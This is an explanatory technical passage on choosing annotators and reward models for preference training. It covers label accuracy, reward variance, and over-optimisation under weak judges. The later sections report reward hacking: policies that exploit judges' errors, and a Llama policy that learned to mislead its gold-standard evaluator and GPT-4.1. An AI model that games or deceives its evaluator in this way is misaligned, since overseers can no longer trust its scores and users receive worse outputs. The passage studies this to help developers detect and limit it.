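Model size indicates which generator is better on average, so it can label a pair only when the responses come from different models. If one model writes both, the label is a guess that will be right half the time. Labeling by size therefore doesn't work for many common methods, including the SimPO experiments, where one model wrote all five responses to each prompt. It also doesn't work for online training when both responses come from the current policy.

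A developer can avoid this by pairing the policy's response with one from a weaker model, as Geng and colleagues did with Llama 3.1 8B. But the policy can't learn from these pairs which of its own responses are best, and the gain in that experiment was small.

Size is also an unreliable guide to quality across model families. For example, Gemma 2 2B does much better on benchmarks than Qwen1.5 4B, which has twice as many parameters. A developer can rank the models by benchmark scores instead, if suitable benchmarks exist for the task. For a quality that doesn't improve with size or general ability, such as standing by a correct answer, the pairs need labels from an annotator that can recognise it, either a prompted judge or a small model trained on human labels.

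Annotator quality probably matters most when one model writes all the responses, because those responses tend to be closer in quality than responses from models of very different sizes. This may partly explain why replacing PairRM with ArmoRM in the SimPO experiments made more difference than changing judges did in *Tulu 3*, although PairRM was also a much weaker annotator than any of the Tulu judges.

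## Whether an annotator's benchmark accuracy predicts the trained model

Benchmark accuracy can identify very bad annotators, but it poorly predicts which of several good ones will train the best policy. When researchers trained policies with nine popular reward models, the one that ranked first on RewardBench produced one of the worst policies. In another study, reward models up to 19 points apart on a newer benchmark trained almost equally good policies. Accuracy is more informative when developers measure it on prompts and responses like those in training. For reinforcement learning, the distance between an annotator's scores matters as well as their order.

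### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) tests Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark meant to predict how good a policy will be when trained with a given reward model. For this test, members of the public compared nine policies that were trained the same way except for the annotator.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. Most came from users of Chatbot Arena, and 1,000 came from tests of knowledge and mathematics. Each of the nine reward models scored every response, and the response it scored highest for each prompt became the chosen one. The researchers selected the rejected response by drawing a random rank for each prompt, such as ninth out of 16, and used the same rank for all nine models.

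They trained a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on each set of pairs. The nine trained models were on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024, along with three unmodified Llama models. Users cast 12,190 votes, so each model was in about 2,000 comparisons.

The table gives each policy's Arena score and its reward model's accuracy on two parts of PPE. One part contains 16,038 pairs of answers that Chatbot Arena users voted on, and the other contains pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer.

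| Reward model | Accuracy on human votes | Accuracy on correct answers | Arena score of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 66.6% | 69% | 1216 |
| Athene 8B | 64.6% | 62% | 1209 |
| InternLM2 7B | 62.1% | 60% | 1204 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 59.1% | 64% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 60.6% | 61% | 1189 |
| None (starting model) | – | – | 1178 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 62.4% | 61% | 1176 |
| Skywork Gemma 27B | 56.6% | 56% | 1173 |
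| InternLM2 20B | 61.0% | 63% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 59.3% | 61% | 1172 |

Arena scores work like chess ratings, so the 44-point difference between the best and worst policies means that people would prefer the best one about 56% of the time, excluding ties. The best policy scored 38 points higher than the starting model, which is about three quarters of the gap between the starting model and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which scored 1228.

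Four of the nine reward models did not improve the policy. ArmoRM came fifth, and its policy would beat the starting model only about 52% of the time. Each score has a margin of error of roughly ten points, so this gain is uncertain. Reward model size did not predict the results either, since the largest model came last and the 7B InternLM2 model did much better than the 20B one.

The annotator mattered more here than in the comparison of five judges in *Tulu 3*, probably because one model wrote all 16 responses.

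### What nine policies can show

RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the Arena results. The Skywork 27B model, which led RewardBench, tied for second-last place. Its labels had also done worse than a lower-ranked judge's in *AIR*. Frick and colleagues had picked popular reward models that already did well on RewardBench, so the result means that the benchmark couldn't distinguish between the leading models, not that a very low score is harmless.

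Accuracy on human votes was the best predictor. Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 between their evaluations and the Arena results, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. It reached 0.80 when they gave most weight to the kinds of prompt on which each reward model was weakest. They also tested how well each reward model ranked 20 well-known language models by overall quality, but this had almost no relation to the quality of the policy, perhaps because training depends on individual pairs rather than averages over thousands of them.

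With only nine policies, however, a correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also compared more than 70 combinations of metric and prompt type, and the highest of so many correlations is likely to be higher than its true value.

Much of the relationship depends on the two Athene models. In the table, the correlation between accuracy on human votes and Arena score is 0.71 for all nine reward models, but 0.28 without those two. Four of the researchers had helped to develop Athene. Users voted blind, so this connection couldn't have influenced them. However, two related models are weaker evidence for a general rule than two unrelated ones.

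PPE also had an advantage over RewardBench as a predictor because it tested reward models on material close to what they would label. PPE's human votes, most of the training prompts and the final evaluation all came from Chatbot Arena.

ArmoRM led GPT-4o by 5.7 points on RewardBench, but GPT-4o as a judge agreed with Arena users' votes more often, on up to 67.7% of pairs compared with 60.6% for ArmoRM. Overall, ArmoRM did only slightly better than a rule that always picks the longer response, which agreed with users on 59.8% of pairs. But when users preferred the shorter response, ArmoRM agreed with them 56.8% of the time, compared with 6.1% for the rule and 52.7% for GPT-4o. The study didn't train a policy on GPT-4o's labels, so it doesn't show whether the higher overall agreement would have produced a better policy.

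### Moderate accuracy and the best policy

Some researchers argue that very accurate reward models can be worse for training than moderately accurate ones. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three T5 models of up to 770 million parameters to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

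To get reward models of different quality, Chen and colleagues saved copies at many points during training. Accuracy ranged from 49% to 69% for relevance, 64% to 77% for factuality and 44% to 70% for completeness. On all three tasks and for all three policy sizes, the best policy came from a moderately accurate reward model. The researchers suggest that the most accurate reward models caused overfitting, while the moderately accurate ones gave rewards better suited to the task.

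The evidence that moderate accuracy is truly optimal is weak. The evaluators were three other reward models with accuracies of 70% to 78%, hardly better than the best ones being tested. The comparison also favours the middle of the range because it includes many moderately accurate copies and only one most accurate copy. If results vary by chance, the single best policy will probably come from the larger group even when accuracy makes no difference.

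The policies and reward models were also small and old, and the study covered one dataset of 3,853 training questions. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the result needs testing on larger models and other tasks.

Later experiments support the more modest claim that the most accurate annotator isn't always the best one to train with. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) trained policies on 40,000 prompts using copies of a four-billion-parameter judge from different stages of its training. The copy that was most accurate on a fixed test did not necessarily produce the strongest policy.

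### Accurate scores that are too close together

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains how a perfectly accurate reward model can still train a model slowly. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning is also affected by how far apart they are.

Policy-gradient methods, which include PPO, have the policy write responses and then make the high-scoring ones more likely. In the simplest case, each response y has its own adjustable number that sets its probability π(y), and training changes that number in proportion to

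π(y) · ( r(y) − average reward )

If the responses the policy is likely to write all have nearly the same reward, the second factor is close to zero for each of them. A response with an unusual reward doesn't help much if the policy almost never writes it, because the first factor is tiny.

Suppose a policy writes four responses with equal probability, and two reward models score them:

| Response | True quality | Reward model 1 (flat) | Reward model 2 (spread out) |
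|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| D | 0.0 | 0.47 | 0.30 |

The flat model ranks all six pairs correctly. The spread-out model gets two of them wrong, A against B and C against D, so its accuracy is 67%. But the variance of its scores (their average squared distance from the mean) is 0.10, 200 times the flat model's 0.0005.

The policy's average true quality starts at 0.5. After one training step at a learning rate of 1, it rises to 0.517 with the spread-out model and to 0.502 with the flat one, so the gain is almost nine times as large with the less accurate model. With enough training and no penalty for leaving the reference model, the flat model would produce the better policy. It would eventually lead the policy to write only A, whereas the spread-out model would lead it to write only B, which has a quality of 0.6.

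Multiplying the flat model's scores by ten would speed up training in this example. A reward model is harder to fix if it uses most of its range to separate fluent answers from gibberish and gives all the fluent ones similar scores. Rescaling its scores to match another model's overall scale would still leave the scores of the policy's usual responses close together.

Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to variance^(−1/3), where the variance is that of the rewards for the policy's responses. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum tenfold. The same reward model can train one policy quickly and another slowly, because the variance depends on which responses the policy tends to write.

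They tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, with ArmoRM's scores as the true reward. They trained five reward models on ArmoRM's preferences, varying the mix of pairs from the policy's own responses and from UltraFeedback. They also made a flattened copy of ArmoRM that kept its rankings but moved its scores closer together. All the scores were on a common scale. The table leaves out two of the mixed reward models.

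| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Flattened ArmoRM | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the flattened copy raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on an imperfect imitation of ArmoRM worked better than training on ArmoRM itself. With longer training, the policies trained on imitations stopped improving sooner, and their true reward could fall.

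Across the six trained or flattened reward models, the gain in true reward after one pass had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses, and 0.94 with a combination of the two. The researchers had built one of the six to be perfectly accurate but with little variance in its rewards. With so few points, that model has a large effect on the accuracy correlation, so the negative figure doesn't mean that accuracy does harm.

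High variance isn't enough by itself either. In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues used four public reward models to train several policies. For every policy, the reward model with the highest variance produced the largest gain in its own scores, but true quality didn't rise as much because the model was too inaccurate. The reward model that worked best varied by policy.

Prompted judges can have the same problem when they score on a short scale. If a judge gives every response to a prompt an 8, the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

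### Why DPO is less sensitive to flat scores

Because standard DPO uses only the ranking, the flat model's small score differences don't slow learning. If a developer pairs the highest-scoring response with the lowest, the flat model in the example picks A over D, a true quality gap of 1.0, while the spread-out model picks B over C, a gap of only 0.2.

This may partly explain why accuracy predicted the results fairly well in Frick and colleagues' DPO experiment but not in Chen and colleagues' PPO experiments, though the two studies differ in many other ways. Razin and colleagues leave open what role accuracy plays in most other training methods. Flat scores could still matter for variants of DPO that use the size of the gap between scores, or if small random errors change the order of very close scores.

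Accuracy matters most directly in best-of-n selection, where a model writes n responses and a reward model picks one to show the user. No training takes place, so only the reward model's ranking of the responses matters, and a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

### RewardBench 2 and a plateau in training

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) compares these uses on a harder successor to RewardBench. The new benchmark has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased questions from real users. For most prompts, a reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%.

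Scores on the new benchmark, RewardBench 2, predicted performance in best-of-n selection well. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models pick the best of 16 responses to each prompt from seven other benchmarks, and the models' RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of their picks. An earlier benchmark, *RM-Bench* (2024), had shown a similar relationship on code and mathematics.

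Training gave a different result. Malik and colleagues ran PPO once with each of 17 reward models, always starting from the eight-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model as it was before preference training. That model averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks, and DPO on the Tulu preference data had raised the average to 60.3. The best-of-n column in the table covers a different set of benchmarks, so its figures can't be compared with those for PPO.

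| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-n | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built from Tulu models, with Tulu data | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three deliberately poor ones built from Tulu | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Three built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Two built from Tulu, with only Skywork data | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

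In the first group, the reward models' benchmark scores differed by almost 19 points, but the policies' averages differed by only 1.2. The best policy came from a reward model that scored 55.6, and the policy from the reward model that scored 68.7 was slightly worse. Accuracy mattered at the low end. A reward model that scored 42.0 produced less than half of the usual gain, one that scored 21.9 produced almost none, and one that scored 6.1 severely damaged the policy.

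These runs offer little support for the accuracy paradox. Greater accuracy stopped helping past a certain point but didn't consistently make the policy worse. However, Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint from several training settings for each reward model. This hides any decline later in a run, and the differences between reward models might be larger for a developer who couldn't test as many checkpoints.

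### Reward models from the same lineage

The three reward models built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored highest on RewardBench 2 and were the best at best-of-n selection. As annotators for PPO, they raised the policy's average by only about 1.5 points, compared with about 6 for the nine Tulu reward models. The highest-scoring model raised it by 0.4 points. Changing the strength of the penalty for diverging from the reference model didn't close the gap.

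Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct share a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, and differ only in their later training, so matching the policy's size and architecture was not enough for a reward model to do well. Reward models trained only on Skywork data also did worse, even when they were built from the Tulu policy. The Skywork data came from different prompts, so these reward models had less training on the kind of prompt used in PPO.

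The cause of the lineage effect is unclear. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour responses from the model they were built from, but they didn't show that this explains the difference in training. Low reward variance on the Tulu policy's responses could also be the cause. All the PPO runs started from the same policy, so the effect may be smaller with other starting policies.

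When preference pairs are labelled in advance, it seems to matter less whether the annotator and the policy come from the same model family. In the *SimPO* experiments, ArmoRM, which is built from Llama 3, greatly improved a Gemma 2 policy. In Frick and colleagues' study, InternLM2 7B produced one of the best Llama policies, whereas the Llama-based Skywork model brought no gain.

Malik and colleagues advise developers who use PPO to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of downloading the model. Developers would build their own version from the policy they intend to train, using prompts like those in the training run. This costs more than using an existing reward model but may cost less than a failed reinforcement-learning run.

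### Testing an annotator on the policy's own responses

An annotator's accuracy on other models' responses can be misleading. In the experiment with Pythia-2.8B, the most accurate of the five trained reward models on UltraFeedback was the least accurate on the policy's own responses. Razin and colleagues found that reward models of this kind worked poorly for training.

The prompts used to measure accuracy also matter. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) compared ways of predicting which reward model would train the best policy. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted this much less well than accuracy on the UltraFeedback prompts used for training, and it correlated negatively with the policy's improvement. The pattern was similar with another set of prompts and with a true reward other than ArmoRM.

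Verdict accuracy alone may also be too crude a measure for judges that explain themselves. In *R-Align* (2026), the judges' accuracy on one benchmark ranged only from 73% to 76% and had a correlation of 0.37 with the performance of the trained policies. A score that also counted whether the judge's reasoning was sound had a correlation of 0.95. *R-Align* proposed this score, so it needs independent testing, but the result fits the concern that a judge can reach the right verdict for a reason that fails on other responses. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) likewise reports that a benchmark designed for personal preferences predicts best-of-n and PPO results in that area better than general benchmarks do.

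A developer can run a similar test before paying for a full set of labels. The policy generates several responses to prompts from the intended training set, and people mark the better response in a sample of pairs. For mathematics or code, a program can check the answers instead. With 1,000 pairs, an annotator's measured accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points, small enough to distinguish 66% from 60% but not from 64%. At the $0.67 per human label that Lee and colleagues estimated, the sample would cost $670, and the developer could reuse it for every candidate annotator.

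The sample should be large enough to check each type of prompt separately, since Frick and colleagues found that an annotator's accuracy in its weakest categories predicted the policy's performance better than its average accuracy did. For reinforcement learning, the developer should also measure how widely the annotator's scores vary between responses to the same prompt, and favour accurate annotators whose scores vary widely.

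A short training run with each of the best two or three candidates can then reveal problems that the sample missed, as long as no candidate is also the evaluator. If the resulting policies are equally good, as they were for most of the Tulu reward models, the developer can choose the cheapest annotator.

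## Reinforcement learning against a weak judge

A weak annotator can do more harm when it scores a policy throughout training than when it labels a fixed dataset beforehand. In reinforcement learning, the policy moves towards whatever scores well, including responses that the annotator overrates. True quality typically rises and then falls, even as the annotator's score keeps climbing. Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking. Stronger annotators tend to delay the decline and allow a higher peak, but close agreement with a trusted judge doesn't prevent the decline. In one 2026 experiment, quality fell under a judge that matched the trusted one on 90% of pairs.

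### How training finds an annotator's mistakes

An example adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how a mostly accurate annotator can become useless. A policy answers a prompt with response A 49% of the time, B 49% and C 2%, and their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The annotator's score is 60% true quality and 40% an irrelevant feature that only C has. The scores are then 0.54 for A, 0.36 for B and 0.64 for C, so the worst response gets the highest score.

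Reinforcement learning with a penalty of strength β moves the policy towards

π_new(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp( r(y) / β )

where r is the annotator's score. The weaker the penalty, the further the policy moves:

| Penalty, β | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Annotator's average score | Average true quality | Annotator's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 | 92% |
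| 0.1 | 78% | 13% | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 | 56% |
| 0.05 | 75% | 2% | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 | 8% |
| 0.02 | 14% | 0% | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0% |

Accuracy here means how often the annotator correctly ranks two different responses from the policy. It starts at 92% because C is rare. Mild training helps, mainly by replacing B with A. Stronger training fills the policy's output with C, and the annotator's accuracy collapses even though its scores haven't changed. If the annotator had labelled a fixed set of pairs from the starting policy, about 8% of the labels would have been wrong however long training lasted.

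Afzali and colleagues found that their small annotator did much worse with the policy's new responses than with fixed pairs. Another reward model of similar size did well with new responses, so live feedback can still work if the annotator can judge what the policy now writes.

The annotator's errors on its highest-scoring responses matter most. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compared simulated reward models that reversed the order of either the best or the worst responses. When the best responses were reversed, the policy could look acceptable while it stayed close to the starting model, but its win rate collapsed as it moved further away. An accuracy score averaged over ordinary pairs is a poor predictor of this collapse, because few of those pairs contain two excellent responses.

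### The gold-reward experiment

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of this effect. Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the gold model, in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these pairs, and then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each. The policy never received the gold model's scores, so they could use those scores to track true quality.

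They also tested best-of-n selection. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Given ten responses, a reward model with 12 million parameters chose "A sponge", which it scored at 0.23 and the gold model scored at 0.48. Given 100, it chose a sentence about tornadoes, which it scored at 0.90 and the gold model scored at −0.34. Results for a single question are erratic, and the pattern becomes smooth only when averaged over many questions. Given 30,000 responses to the riddle, for example, the reward model chose one about potholes that the gold model scored slightly higher than the sponge.

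To measure how far a policy had moved, the researchers used its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting policy. This is the average of log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) over the trained policy's own responses. A KL of 4 means that a typical response is about 55 times as likely under the trained policy as under the starting one. With d for the square root of the KL, the average gold reward R followed

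best-of-n: R = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: R = d · (a − b · log d)

Both formulas start from a gold reward of zero. The coefficient a reflects how much true quality rises as the policy moves, and b reflects how quickly the reward model's errors undo the gain. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula is unreliable very close to the starting policy.

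For reinforcement learning, gold reward peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), where it equals b times that distance. A single value of a fitted reward models of every size, while b became smaller as they grew. Two invented annotators can illustrate the effect, both with a = 1, the weak one with b = 0.5 and the strong one with b = 0.4:

| Distance, d | KL | Gold reward, weak annotator | Gold reward, strong annotator |
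|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.31 | 1.45 |
| 3 | 9 | 1.35 | 1.68 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.23 | 1.78 |
| 6 | 36 | 0.62 | 1.70 |
| 8 | 64 | −0.32 | 1.35 |

The weak annotator's policy peaks at 1.36, at a distance d of 2.7, and the strong annotator's policy peaks at 1.79, at a distance of 4.5. An experiment that stopped at a distance of 1 would find no difference between them. One that stopped at 6 would find a difference of 1.08, and one that compared each policy's best checkpoint would find a difference of 0.43. The length of training can therefore determine whether a study finds that annotator quality matters.

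More data helped, as did larger reward models. With fewer than about 2,000 labelled pairs, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 pairs four times didn't help, but training on 8,000 different pairs did. Policy size mattered less than one might expect. A six-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same distance. Gao and colleagues warned that the formulas might fail for more capable policies that could manipulate the annotator.

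A later study gives the amount of data its own place in the formula. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√( min( log M, K ) )

where M is the number of labelled pairs and K is the KL that training allows. Once K exceeds log M, moving further mostly exploits the reward model's errors. Ignoring constants, raising M from 600 to 300,000 increases log M from 6.4 to 12.6. The policy can then usefully move about twice as far in KL, but the gain rises by only 40%.

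The researchers tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The square-root formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in gold reward with clean labels, and about 95% to 96% when random noise had changed a third of the labels. However, they selected or reweighted existing responses instead of training a policy.

### Over-optimisation with fixed labels

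Offline training avoids new labelling errors but can still over-optimise. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, 2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, and tried seven strengths of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. GPT-4 judged the summaries. As the policies moved further from the starting model, their win rates rose and then fell. With weak penalties, the 6.9-billion-parameter policies did best after only a quarter of the first pass through the data.

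The decline occurred even though nothing scored new responses during these runs. One explanation is that the DPO loss compares only the two responses in each pair and puts little constraint on any others, so a policy can keep lowering its loss while responses that nobody labelled become more likely. The smallest model began to decline almost immediately, while the largest declined very little with IPO. Correcting the loss for length didn't eliminate the decline.

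The usual training statistics, loss and the accuracy of the policy's implicit reward, did not track the quality of its summaries either. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the same rise and fall across offline methods, and reports that a version of DPO that adjusts the KL penalty reaches a better peak than standard DPO.

The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted the offline win rates well. Rafailov and colleagues didn't vary the annotator, so this doesn't show that weak annotators do equal harm in both settings. Offline training can handle a fixed set of annotator errors badly, but it can't cause new ones.

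### Qwen3 judges under a gold standard

The most detailed recent study of live judges is *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, March 2026). It used gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, as the gold standard. This model scored responses in the Tulu 3 preference data from 0 to 9, which gave about 164,000 training examples. The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3 models to reproduce these scores.

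Judges with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to output a score immediately. Others, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion, learned to reason first. The reasoning judges imitated gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning as well as its scores, and then had a round of reinforcement learning that rewarded scores close to gpt-oss-120b's.

The judges supplied the rewards for training three policies: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The training method, GRPO, samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. During training, which ran for up to 1,200 steps, gpt-oss-120b scored the policies' responses to 1,000 held-out prompts.

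Most policies trained with judges that didn't reason eventually earned 9 out of 9 from those judges. Their gold scores rose at first but had fallen badly by the end of training. Larger judges usually led to a higher peak and delayed the fall, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent it. With the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, gold scores dropped to a very low level.

Policies trained with the smallest reasoning judge, which had 1.7 billion parameters, reached higher peak gold scores than those trained with its non-reasoning counterpart. Their scores then fell less, but still fell. With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, gold scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. But when the researchers read 100 responses from a high-scoring Llama policy, they found that it had learned to mislead gpt-oss-120b. Its responses also misled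 GPT-4.1 on a separate benchmark.

The gold scores therefore show that the larger reasoning judges resembled the gold-standard judge closely enough for policies to earn high scores from both, but not that those policies were good. An evaluator can share the training judge's weaknesses even if it is much larger, so people need to read some of the responses.

### Similar agreement, different results

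A judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b before training was a weak predictor of what happened during training. The table gives agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 100 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement.

| Fine-tuned judge | Agreement | Gold score during policy training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning, with written criteria | 89.7 | Also over-optimised |
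| Qwen3-8B, reasoning without imitating gpt-oss-120b | 86.0 | Also over-optimised |
| Qwen3-8B, about 43 tokens of reasoning | 79.9 | Over-optimised more than with 200 tokens |
| Qwen3-8B, about 200 tokens | 86.0 | Better, but on average below the 980-token judge |
| Qwen3-8B, about 980 tokens | 89.3 | Kept rising |
| Qwen3-4B, full reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |

Three of these judges had agreement of about 86, but their policies turned out very differently. Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the gold model's reasoning was essential. Perhaps a judge that has learned the reasoning as well as the scores agrees more closely with the gold model on unfamiliar responses. It would then also be more likely to copy the gold model's mistakes, which would fit what the researchers found when they read the responses.

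Comparing responses in pairs gave similar results. An 8-billion-parameter judge that didn't reason matched gpt-oss-120b on 90.0% of pairs, but its policy still over-optimised severely. A reasoning judge of the same size matched it on 94.8%, and its policy reached a high gold score. If the errors had been random, 90% accuracy would have required only 1.6 times as much data. But in reinforcement learning, the policy moves towards the errors that raise its score, so these errors can come to dominate even when they are rare.

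Without fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B was a poor substitute for a fine-tuned judge. Its scores for the policies rose quickly even when it reasoned, but the policies improved only slightly when scored by gpt-oss-120b. Reasoning judges also needed a lot of compute. Training for 1,200 steps took about 120 hours, with 32 A100 graphics processors for the policy and another 32 for the judge. Training with pairwise judges took about six times as long on the same hardware.

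### A cheap verifier on medical prompts

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that training against a weak judge measurably harmed performance on an outside benchmark. The judge, or verifier, checks each response against a rubric, which is a list of written criteria. The study compared a weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with the majority of a reference panel 76% to 82% of the time, with a stronger one, gpt-oss-120b, which agreed 92% of the time but cost substantially more to run.

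The researchers tested the medical policies on HealthBench, which was independent of both the verifiers and the panel. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The policy trained with gpt-oss-120b kept improving and reached 0.316 at the last checkpoint. Stopping the cheaper GPT-4o-mini run at its peak would have avoided the decline but still left it 0.023 behind.

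Checking answers with an exact program rules out the possibility that the evaluator was fooled too. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter policy with deliberately weakened verifiers while an exact program scored every response. Compared with training on the exact reward, training with one verifier that accepted too many answers lowered the true reward in every repeat, and significantly in most. A second overly lenient verifier, with a different design, did even more harm. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) warns that policies also easily exploit language models that judge mathematics without special training.

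Live scoring by a weak judge doesn't always fail, however, as Lee and colleagues' good results with the Extra-Small PaLM 2 judge show.

### Stronger penalties and early stopping

Since the decline comes with distance, one possible remedy is a larger penalty for leaving the starting policy. In the three-response example, the strongest penalty gave the best result because it kept C rare. But in experiments by Gao and colleagues, a penalty didn't improve the gold reward at any given distance. It mostly made the policy stop moving sooner, much as early stopping would. They caution that this result may depend on the training settings.

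Liu and colleagues also found little benefit from the penalty. They trained the Llama policy with the non-reasoning 14-billion-parameter judge, using four penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1. The policy over-optimised at every weight.

Early stopping can preserve a gain that further training would destroy, as the HealthBench results show. The judge's score doesn't show when quality has peaked, so a developer needs a separate evaluation at regular intervals, preferably with some human ratings. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends both monitoring and limiting how far the model moves from its starting point, but notes that gentler optimisation doesn't repair an unreliable reward.

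### Combining or refreshing judges

An ensemble combines the scores of several judges, so that a response has to score well with more than one. Suppose three judges each overrate a certain kind of bad response 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority will overrate it 10.4% of the time, and all three will do so only 0.8% of the time. If they make their errors on the same responses, all three will overrate it 20% of the time, and the ensemble will be no better than one judge.

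Aouad and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ensembles reduced over-optimisation. But *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) found errors that persisted despite ensembling, stronger judges and instructions to recompute the answer. The errors appeared with both Qwen and Gemma policies. Several judges from different companies may therefore offer less protection than expected, especially if they learned from similar data.

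Refreshing the annotator deals with the policy's new responses more directly. The developer collects labels on them, trains a new reward model and continues training the policy. By Gao and colleagues' formula, splitting a run of length d into k such rounds adds b · d · log k to the gold reward. For the weak annotator in the earlier table, one run to a distance of 6 yields 0.62, while two runs of 3 yield 1.35 each, or 2.70 in total. This assumes that each new reward model is as reliable for the current policy as the first was for the starting policy.

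The gains are more limited in practice. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated repeated rounds of RLHF with a gold reward model. Over-optimisation shrank with each round but never disappeared, and improvements began to level off after three rounds. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most robust approach, though it left the policy less room to improve. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) instead updates the reward model during the run, using the policy's internal activations. In one of its examples, an ordinary reward model had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies.

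### Written criteria

Rubrics can make a judge much more accurate by making its task more specific. When Liu and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B criteria that gpt-oss-120b had written for each prompt, its agreement with gpt-oss-120b rose from 41.7 to 60.9. Fine-tuning Qwen3-14B without the criteria raised agreement to 87.8, and adding the criteria raised it to 89.7. Policies trained with the fine-tuned judge and its criteria still over-optimised.

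The GPT-4o-mini run also used rubrics, so good criteria don't make up for a judge that applies them badly. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that changing the rubrics during training, or adding criteria for what a response must not do, can help. A developer who uses a cheap judge could update the criteria whenever people find responses the judge has overrated.
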